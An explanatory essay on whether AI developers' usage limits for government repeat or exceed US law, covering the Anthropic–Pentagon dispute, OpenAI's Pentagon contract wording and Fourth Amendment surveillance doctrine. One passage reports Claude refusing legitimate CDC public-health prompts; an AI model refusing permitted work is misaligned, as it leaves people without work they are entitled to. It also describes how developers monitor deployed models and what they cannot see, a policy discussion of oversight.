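# AI Usage Limits on Government: Those That Repeat Constitutional Law and Those That Go Beyond It

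## What limits do AI developers place on government use, and why are they disputed?

Companies that build large AI models usually restrict how those models can be used. Anyone who signs up for Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, accepts a policy that lists forbidden uses. Government agencies also accept a policy, but their list is often different. A usage limit is a developer's rule against a particular use of its model. It may be written into a policy or contract, or built into the system itself.

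A law-mirroring limit forbids only what binding law already forbids the user. For example, if an agency needs a warrant to read a citizen's email, a developer adds nothing to the agency's duties by barring it from using the model to read email without one. An agency that accepts a law-exceeding limit gives up at least some uses that the law permits.

Between autumn 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) disagreed over two usage limits. One covered mass domestic surveillance, meaning the bulk collection or analysis of data on a country's own people without individual suspicion. US law has no defined term for this. The other covered fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action.

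### What each form of limit can enforce

The best public record of Anthropic's arrangements is the undisputed-facts section of the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in one of the company's two lawsuits against the government. The court sided with Anthropic on most claims, so its inferences about motive warrant more caution than the facts both parties accepted.

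A usage policy is a published list of rules that binds customers because they agree to it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes part of Anthropic's general policy, which bars customers from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" or to track a person's location without consent.

A contract can loosen or tighten that list for one customer. Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may tailor restrictions for a government body after weighing factors including the agency's legal authorities, the safeguards against misuse and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The Department of War had its own tailored policy, which the district court described as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly observe how the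 Department used the model. Once the Department was running a model, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. If an analyst had broken the surveillance limit, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only if somebody told the company. It could then have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This training applies even when the model runs on a classified network that the developer cannot see. Because the model has little means of checking who is asking or under what authority, it can refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency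 suspected malice or even negligence.

Government lawyers nonetheless objected to this form of limit, arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery to suit its own moral and policy judgments. Any developer could in principle do this, because training happens before the customer sees the model. But it is undisputed that the Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use.

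The last form of limit is the technical safeguard, software that monitors traffic in real time. On commercial Claude, it can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, it cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

So the two limits in the dispute were promises. Apart from whatever refusals training had left in the model, Anthropic held no switch.

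### Which law, and who can change it

The Pentagon wanted to replace the limits with an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. The protection such a clause gives depends on which law prohibits a use, because some ranks of US federal law are far easier to change than others.

| Rank | Who makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
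| Constitution | The states, by ratification | Two-thirds of each house of Congress to propose an amendment, three-quarters of the states to ratify it |
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; courts can refuse to apply one that conflicts with the Constitution |
| Executive order | The President, under a power that the Constitution or a statute grants | The same President or a later one; in some cases Congress |
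| Department policy | The department's head or officials under that person | The department itself, within the limits of everything above |

Treaties and statutes both outrank federal regulations, as the Heritage Foundation explains in an essay on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This matters for weapons because part of the law that governs them is international.

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, describes executive orders as powerful but impermanent. An order has legal effect only if the President had authority to issue it. Courts can review it, and a successor can generally revoke it. Congress can undo an order that rests on power it delegated, but the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* adds that Congress cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers the Constitution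 gives to the President alone.

Safeguards that exist only as department policy are the easiest to change, because the department's leaders can drop them without outside agreement. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI.

Officials tend not to distinguish statutes from department regulations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that existing safeguards were enough. For surveillance, he cited laws that had "been run through the democratic process", Breaking Defense reported. For autonomy, he cited regulations that the Department itself had issued over the years. Congress would have to change the surveillance statutes, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite many of its own regulations.

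### The dispute to March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic loosened its terms for them early on. The company's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design and use, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

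The Department gained access to Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms in March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work while the usage restrictions were in force.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a direct agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), from the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, lists awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's announcement advertised its "strict usage policies" as a reason Claude suited national-security work, so it is hard to argue that the Department did not know there were limits when it signed the agreement.

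Anthropic's limits on defence use narrowed over time. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October, citing a source, that Anthropic planned to let defence customers conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. By January 2026, its policy for the Department permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, stayed in place throughout. Press reports that quoted the broad language on weapons and tracking in Anthropic's general policy therefore described a much wider ban than the one in dispute.

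The dispute itself began in autumn 2025, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its whole workforce access to AI models. The Department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the Department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop two of them. From 4 December, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" wording be put into all the Department's AI contracts.

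Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operational decisions beyond the usage policies themselves. Still, the call Michael described is the closest thing in the record to a veto. Granting exceptions on request makes a contract more flexible, but a military planner could understandably dislike leaving a company executive to decide case by case, possibly in an emergency.

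On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Department had plenty of other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would either treat the company as a danger to national security by formally designating it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from its systems and contracts, or treat it as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

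Anthropic responded publicly two days later with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another provider. He gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them and proper guardrails did not exist. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, as incompatible with democratic values whether or not the technology worked. He conceded that some of it might currently be legal, but "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was an agency buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, then using AI to assemble them into a picture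 of each person's life.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and other agencies that depended on it. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

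Anthropic then received two formal letters on 4 March, both dated the day before. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, one relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a separate law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Neither letter imposed the total boycott that Hegseth had announced. In the litigation over § 3252, government lawyers acknowledged that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

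Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. His grounds included Anthropic's hostility in the press and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after the § 3252 designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic challenged both designations. The California court ruled against the government on § 3252 in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

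### The democratic objection

One of the grounds Michael gave in his memorandum was the substance of the limits. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He had made the same objection during the talks, when he told reporters that the Pentagon would not let a company dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" and called that "not democratic".

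Put generally, the democratic-legitimacy objection is that a company not accountable to voters should not decide which lawful things an elected government may do. On this view, only Congress and the President may prohibit a use they have left open, and a supplier that prohibits it by contract makes a decision that belongs to officials whom voters can remove.

The objection depends largely on the word "lawful". It seems to have no force against a limit that merely repeats the law, because the government loses nothing it was entitled to do. It seems to apply to Anthropic's limit on weapons that pick their own targets, since no rule as familiar as the Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids them. It may also apply to the surveillance limit. The Fourth Amendment restrains government searches, but Amodei's concession about legal surveillance is a reason to doubt that this limit only restates existing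 law.

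## How can one tell whether a limit repeats the law or goes beyond it?

A limit repeats the law if the law already bars the same user from every use that the limit forbids. If the limit forbids any uses that the law allows that user, it goes beyond the law for those uses.

A limit can leave out most of what the law forbids and still be law-mirroring. For example, a rule against reading citizens' email without a warrant is law-mirroring even though it doesn't cover bribery or torture. But a limit that bans even one lawful use is law-exceeding, so the label doesn't distinguish a ban that includes one lawful use nobody wants from a ban on something the Pentagon does every day.

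Whether a limit repeats the law or goes beyond it also depends on who is using the AI. Federal law restricts soldiers in domestic policing far more tightly than it restricts police officers, so the same limit could repeat the law for an army and go beyond it for a police force.

### Uses that no one has ruled on

The test assumes that someone knows which uses are in U. Some uses are unsettled, meaning that no court or legislature has clearly decided whether they are lawful. P can therefore include uses that the law clearly forbids, uses that it clearly permits, and unsettled uses.

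A ban on mass domestic surveillance covers parts of all three. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column on the legal website Lawfare, writes that it is legal to film everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and match their faces against pictures of known terrorists. He calls it "wildly illegal" to target Americans' communications in bulk without warrants for the individuals.

A limit on buying phone-location records in bulk falls between repeating the law and going beyond it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. But *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) says no independent court has decided whether an agency may buy such records instead of getting a warrant. The executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that agencies may do so.

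Some commentators consider most uses of purchased data clearly lawful. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national-security lawyer, calls mass analysis of purchased data legal, except for certain phone-location records. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because nobody has forbidden the practice and an agency will keep treating it as lawful until somebody does. But that is different from a decision that it is lawful, so a developer that bans the practice cannot know today whether its ban exceeds the law.

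Much depends on whether a limit names an activity or refers to the law. "No bulk tracking of Americans' locations" names an activity, so it forbids the same thing however courts later rule, and it can cover conduct that is unlawful, lawful or legally unsettled. "No unlawful surveillance" forbids only what the law forbids, and where the law is unsettled, the limit's scope is equally uncertain.

### What can change the result

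The answer depends first on the rank of the law that the limit repeats, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives but not the Fourth Amendment. It is debatable whether a directive should count as law in this comparison. A directive binds officers while it is in force, but the Pentagon is legally free to change it. A contract that held the Pentagon to the current version would take away that freedom, and to that extent the limit would go beyond the law.

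Whether a limit repeats the law or goes beyond it can depend on whether the clause refers to the law as it stood at signing or as it changes. A fixed reference prohibits what was unlawful on the day of signing, while a moving reference prohibits what is unlawful on the day of use. The two are identical at first. If the law later becomes looser, the fixed reference keeps the old prohibition and the limit begins to exceed the law, while the moving reference loosens too. If the law becomes stricter, the choice hardly matters, since the new law binds the government regardless of the contract. A fixed reference therefore protects only against loosening, which is the case that worries most critics of "all lawful uses".

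Qualifiers narrow what a limit prohibits. A ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves out surveillance that is a by-product of something else, and a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring leaves out monitoring under any constraint at all. With such qualifiers, a limit that sounds as if it goes beyond the law may prohibit only what the law already prohibits.

The comparison of P and U covers only prohibitions. Two limits can forbid the same uses even if only one gives the developer a way to detect or stop a breach. That difference affects whether a limit that repeats the law is worth having.

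### OpenAI's original clauses

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the best text for trying the test because the company published some of the wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated 28 February, announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It then quoted clauses from the contract, which rely on other rules throughout.

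| Subject of the clause | Rule it refers to | Who could loosen that rule |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Applicable law, operational requirements, safety and oversight protocols | Congress for statutes; the Department for its own requirements and protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | Any law, regulation or Department policy that requires human control | The Department, wherever only its own policy requires control |
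| Other high-stakes decisions | The same authorities, where they require a human's approval | The Department, wherever only its own policy requires approval |
| Testing of autonomous systems | Directive 3000.09, the Department's weapons-autonomy policy, in the version of 25 January 2023 | The Department |
| Private information in intelligence work | Fourth Amendment; two statutes, of 1947 and 1978; Executive Order 12333 on intelligence; Department directives | Anyone from the amending majorities down to the Department, depending on the rule |
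| Domestic law enforcement | The Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's part in policing, and other applicable law | Congress |

The opening clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the items in the table's first row. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, find that these conditions add no real restriction. Consistency with applicable law repeats "lawful", and the Department decides its own operational requirements. Safety protocols could in principle forbid something lawful, but the military would probably set them.

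The weapons clause forbids the Department to use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Without the quoted condition, the ban would go beyond the law. The condition limits it to cases that an existing rule already covers, so the clause prohibits only uses that are already unlawful, if breaking Department policy counts as unlawful. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same kind of condition. OpenAI's red line on weapons has no such condition, so it is broader than the clause meant to secure it.

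Besides the clause, OpenAI says that it runs its models only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. *All Lawful Use* replies that a model in a data centre could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. If the contract includes the cloud-only term, it forbids something the law permits, but it restricts only where the software can run.

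On surveillance, the original text promised that any handling of private information in intelligence work would comply with the listed authorities, which only repeats the law. The next sentence barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Read literally, the sentence would allow a monitoring programme with any internal rules. The policing clause also repeats the law, since it allows whatever the Posse Comitatus Act and other law allow.

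OpenAI's explanation fits this result. It said that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract explicitly excluded it from lawful use. By that account, the surveillance limit bans only what is already illegal. Amodei had conceded two days earlier that some mass surveillance may be legal, and Laperruque reads the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign that the government thinks so too. If they are right, OpenAI's published clauses did not prohibit that lawful surveillance. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the original wording left too many questions about AI-enabled surveillance unanswered, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

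### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI could still claim to have gone beyond the law in one respect. It said in its announcement that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the current standards would continue to apply even if the government changed them. When asked about "applicable law", Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said the company meant the law at the time of signing. If so, the contract's limits would exceed the law as soon as the government relaxed it.

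Howard and Versweyveld argue that a court would read the references to law as including later changes to it. Some of the cases they cite are not relevant. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Supreme Court let a railway stop honouring free lifetime passes because Congress had since banned them. OpenAI has the opposite problem, a later law or policy that forbids less. The Department can obey a more permissive law and still keep a promise to do less than that law allows.

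*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is closer. Savings banks had signed contracts requiring them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, which is nearly the same wording as "consistent with applicable law". On Howard and Versweyveld's account, the Court read this as a duty to follow the rules as they changed. They add that drafters of international investment agreements who want to fix the law at the date of signing write a special "freezing clause", which would be pointless if ordinary references already had that effect. OpenAI has published no such clause. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the released text would stop the Department from changing the policies the text cites.

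OpenAI's best textual evidence is the date attached to Directive 3000.09. Howard and Versweyveld dismiss the sentence containing that date as a description of current policy that creates no duty. That seems too quick, because the sentence uses the word "must" and a court might hesitate to treat part of a contract as mere information. But even if OpenAI is right about that sentence, it covers verification and testing, while the sentence about human control has no date and refers to whatever "Department policy" requires. The contract would then freeze the duty to test a weapon but leave the Department free to relax the duty to keep a human in control.

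No court has ruled on this legal argument. Still, the moving reading is more likely given the published words, and the intention Mulligan attributes to the company would carry little weight unless the Department shared it.

### The additions of 2 March

After users and its own employees protested, OpenAI published two new sentences. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment and the same two statutes, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans.

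The opening phrase allows two readings. It may reinforce a free-standing ban, which is how OpenAI presents it. The ban then covers lawful surveillance too, and the limit clearly exceeds the law. Or the phrase may condition the ban, so that the Department gives up only the surveillance that those laws forbid. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the structure of the published text favours this narrower reading (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). The breadth of the sentence supports her. It contains no word like "mass" or "bulk", so a free-standing ban would stop the Department from using the model on even one American whom a court had authorised it to watch. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over a narrower request than that.

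The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance, compliance may depend on how an official describes a task, regardless of what information about Americans the task turns up. Similarly, EFF notes that the government has maintained for years that its mass collection of Americans' communications is only incidental to collecting foreigners'.

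The second sentence covers commercially available information. "For the avoidance of doubt", the Department understands the limitation to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI presents this as an explicit ban on using AI on purchased records, the practice Amodei had described.

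Of all the surveillance wording OpenAI has published, this sentence has the strongest case for going beyond the law. It is also hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of the sentence before it, which is that it forbids only unlawful surveillance. On that reading, the Department would be admitting here that the law already bars it from deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The government has not admitted this in public and continues to buy the data. The Department more likely accepted a new limit, at least where the law is unsettled.

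It is unclear how much the Department gave up. Laperruque points out that US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data drawn from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking of them. He also notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean only collecting data, not searching data it already holds. An agency could try that argument here, but the clause covers the "use" of bought data as well as its procurement, which weakens the argument. The sentence also records what the Department "understands", which is easier to reinterpret than a plain promise would have been.

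The clause probably bars an analyst from tracking one named American through purchased phone records, which no court or statute clearly forbids. But it may well forbid nothing when an analyst loads a bulk dataset to look for foreigners and finds Americans in it.

OpenAI also said that day that the Department had affirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. No law stops the NSA from using a commercial language model, so this limit goes well beyond the law, and no qualifier weakens it. But OpenAI has not quoted a clause that contains it, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has publicly doubted that one exists. If one does, Laperruque wants to know whether it covers joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the Department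 to run its searches.

OpenAI has since published a broader definition of its own in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), a post of 8 July that introduced principles the company applies to its existing work for the Department. OpenAI rejects domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", wording that again depends on what some authority has permitted. But it also rejects inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. That rule does not refer to the law, and some of what it covers is probably lawful. The principles are company policy, though, and OpenAI has described its contractual restrictions only as "consistent with" them.

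### What is not public

The results above rest on a few paragraphs of the contract, and a definition or an order-of-precedence clause elsewhere in it could reverse any of them. When Axios reported the additions on 3 March, its sources said the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. OpenAI told reporters in September that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but it did not publish the text.

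A freedom-of-information lawsuit has since led to the release of more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The pages include an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February, three days before the company announced the new surveillance wording. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might show what OpenAI can see and stop, but the government blacked out the whole section.

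Another released document has caused a dispute about what OpenAI signed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract version numbered P00003. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that the released document is an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the executed contract does not contain it. The lawsuit had asked only for executed documents. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was one, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. The dispute bears on the limits because OpenAI counts its control over refusals and filters among its main protections.

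Tillipman also points out that OpenAI has not said what type of legal instrument the agreement is. Under federal procurement rules, the type determines what a company can do about a breach.

### Would anyone fight over a limit that only repeats the law?

Wittes offers a way to judge a limit without seeing the contract. Anthropic must have meant its surveillance limit to restrict some lawful surveillance, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. A ban on unlawful surveillance, which Wittes calls the obvious way to define the limit, would therefore have been redundant.

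An "all lawful uses" clause permits everything outside U, so adding a ban P that lies inside U removes nothing from what the clause permits. If the two sides fight hard over the ban, some of P is probably outside U. Amodei's concession about legal surveillance supports this inference in Anthropic's case. The same reasoning casts doubt on whether OpenAI's original clauses went beyond the law, since the Pentagon accepted them within days of refusing Anthropic's. But Tillipman offers another reason for the Pentagon's acceptance: OpenAI's structure left interpretation to the government and removed the risk that a vendor might disable the system mid-operation.

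Wittes thinks Anthropic should say openly which lawful surveillance its limit covers. He would rule out the government's covert bulk acquisition of data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, "whether it is doing so legally or not", but not its analysis of data it has lawfully acquired. His version is clearer than Anthropic's, but it would permit much of what worried Amodei, since in Amodei's example the harm comes from what AI does with the records after the government buys them.

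A limit that forbids nothing new may still not be redundant, because it might give someone new the power to act on a violation. People whom an agency watches in secret seldom find out, and courts have often refused to let them sue. A company with a contractual right could act in cases where they cannot.

An "all lawful uses" clause already provides most of that, though, because an unlawful use falls outside the permission and so breaches the contract whether or not a separate clause forbids it. OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that would presumably be true even without a surveillance clause. A separate ban helps mainly by naming the forbidden conduct, which leaves less room to argue about what "lawful" covers.

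Contract remedies are also slow. In an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, a company that objects must usually keep performing and claim money later. Much of the reporting suggests that the AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible. The standard disputes statute does not apply to these agreements, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Termination comes after the violation, and even then it may not work. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Wittes's argument therefore still holds when a company has remedies it cannot use in practice.

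A government's opposition to a limit does not show that the limit goes beyond the law if the developer can enforce it while the system is running. OpenAI says that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. If the stack blocked only unlawful surveillance, it would forbid nothing new, but a government would still have reason to fight it, because it would stop violations that might otherwise stay secret for years.

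No filter can match the law exactly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused legitimate public-health prompts, and a surveillance filter would make similar mistakes. A limit that repeats the law on paper will therefore go somewhat beyond it once software enforces it. Tillipman asks which term prevails if OpenAI's safety stack blocks something that "all lawful purposes" permits. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would want "all lawful purposes" to prevail. OpenAI has published no clause that settles the question.

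## Does a ban on mass domestic surveillance only repeat the Constitution?

A ban on mass domestic surveillance is the usual example of a limit that mirrors existing law. The Fourth Amendment already protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and OpenAI defended its surveillance clause partly by saying that the Department considered such surveillance illegal. But the Amendment restrains only searches and seizures, and much of what people call surveillance is neither. If an agency can learn something without a search or seizure, the Amendment does not require a warrant, however many people the agency learns about.

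### What counts as a search

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that courts applying the Fourth Amendment ask whether officials conducted a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and emergencies are the main exception. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must describe what the officers may search. Bulk surveillance can hardly meet that standard, since nobody can show probable cause against a whole population.

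Courts once decided whether a search had occurred mainly by looking for a physical intrusion. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. The Court found a search even though the agents never entered the booth and had only 18 minutes of recordings. It reasoned that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something that a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

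The *Katz* test does not protect what people show the public, and for decades it protected almost nothing they showed a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials. The National Security Agency later relied on that decision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The doctrine covers far more information now than it did in the 1970s, because companies keep records of most things their customers do.

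The main exception is location. In 1983 the Court ruled that police could use a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin without a warrant, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. By 2012 police could attach a GPS device to a car and log all its movements for weeks, and five Justices in *United States v. Jones* thought such tracking was a search even on public roads. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended their reasoning to phones. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to.

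The government argued in *Carpenter* that the suspect had shared his location with the carrier, just as Smith had shared the numbers he dialled. The Court disagreed because a week of movements reveals far more than a list of phone numbers, and people who carry a phone because modern life requires one are not really choosing to share where they go. The Court was also troubled that carriers keep these records on everyone, which lets police look back at the movements of people they did not suspect at the time. It left open whether police could take less than a week of data without a warrant.

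### Two hours of location data

The Court answered that question on 29 June 2026. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on every phone inside a given area at a given time. Google had such data because its Location History service recorded the location of users' phones about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius that included the credit union and a church next door. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of wider movements for nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

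The government claimed that none of this was a search, because two hours was too short to reveal much and because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Six Justices rejected the claim, although one of them, Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. Kagan replied that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers who can choose any two hours from a store of everyone's movements effectively have access to all of it. She answered the argument about Chatrie's choice by writing that people do not open their private information to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

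*Chatrie* changed how some usage limits compare with the Constitution. Suppose a developer forbids an agency to demand, without a warrant, two hours of location data on everyone near a protest. When Amodei and Hegseth fell out in February, it was unclear whether that limit exceeded the law, because the appeals court in Chatrie's case had split seven to seven on whether such a demand was a search. Since the decision in June, the same limit has largely repeated the Constitution.

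It is less certain whether the Constitution forbids geofence searches when police have a warrant. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in this case was valid and sent that issue back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the later stages of the warrant unlawful, because the officers chose for themselves which phones to examine more closely. A ban on all geofence searches could therefore go beyond what the law already forbids.

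It is also unclear how far *Chatrie* extends beyond location data. Gorsuch, who would abandon the third-party doctrine, asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". The majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and it repeated that location data differ in kind from bank records and dialled numbers. But Kagan compared Location History with emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. The ruling doesn't settle how courts should treat browsing histories and shopping records, which fall between a calendar and a bank statement.

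The Pentagon is also in a different position from the police. The warrant rule that Kagan described applies to officials looking for evidence of a crime. In 1972 the Court required warrants for wiretaps on domestic groups that the government considered a security threat, but it left open whether the government needs warrants to watch foreign powers and their agents. An intelligence agency can therefore argue that a warrantless search was reasonable in some cases where the police could not.

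### Data that agencies buy

Police in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* made companies hand over data. Agencies can often buy similar data instead. Personal data that anyone can purchase, such as location records, is called commercially available information. Amodei noted that intelligence agencies have acknowledged that buying such records raises privacy concerns.

Kagan's opinion does not discuss purchases, and its wording could support either side. She wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which describes an order rather than a purchase, but also that they conduct a search "when they acquire that information", which would cover a purchase too. Courts usually read such phrases in light of the facts, and Google had handed over its data under a warrant rather than selling it.

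The government's best argument is that data brokers sell voluntarily. If any advertiser can buy a record of someone's movements, it is hard to say that society expects the record to stay private. But a purchased record reveals as much as one obtained by court order, and the phone's owner had no more real choice about creating it. The Supreme Court based *Carpenter* on those two facts, so a court that follows its reasoning would probably treat the purchase as a search, though none has yet done so.

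Privacy advocates read *Chatrie* in much the same way. The Center for Democracy & Technology celebrated the ruling, saying police could no longer treat phone location data as "theirs for the taking", according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But Don Bell of The Constitution Project told the site that Congress still needed to outlaw buying such data without a warrant.

Even a ruling that agencies need a warrant to buy location data would not cover most of what brokers sell, such as records of purchases, browsing and memberships. *Miller* suggests that an agency needs no warrant for many of these records. The Fourth Amendment mainly governs how the government gets information. Kagan quoted an old rule that a search is "good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up. If buying each set of records was not a search, combining them afterwards is not obviously a search either.

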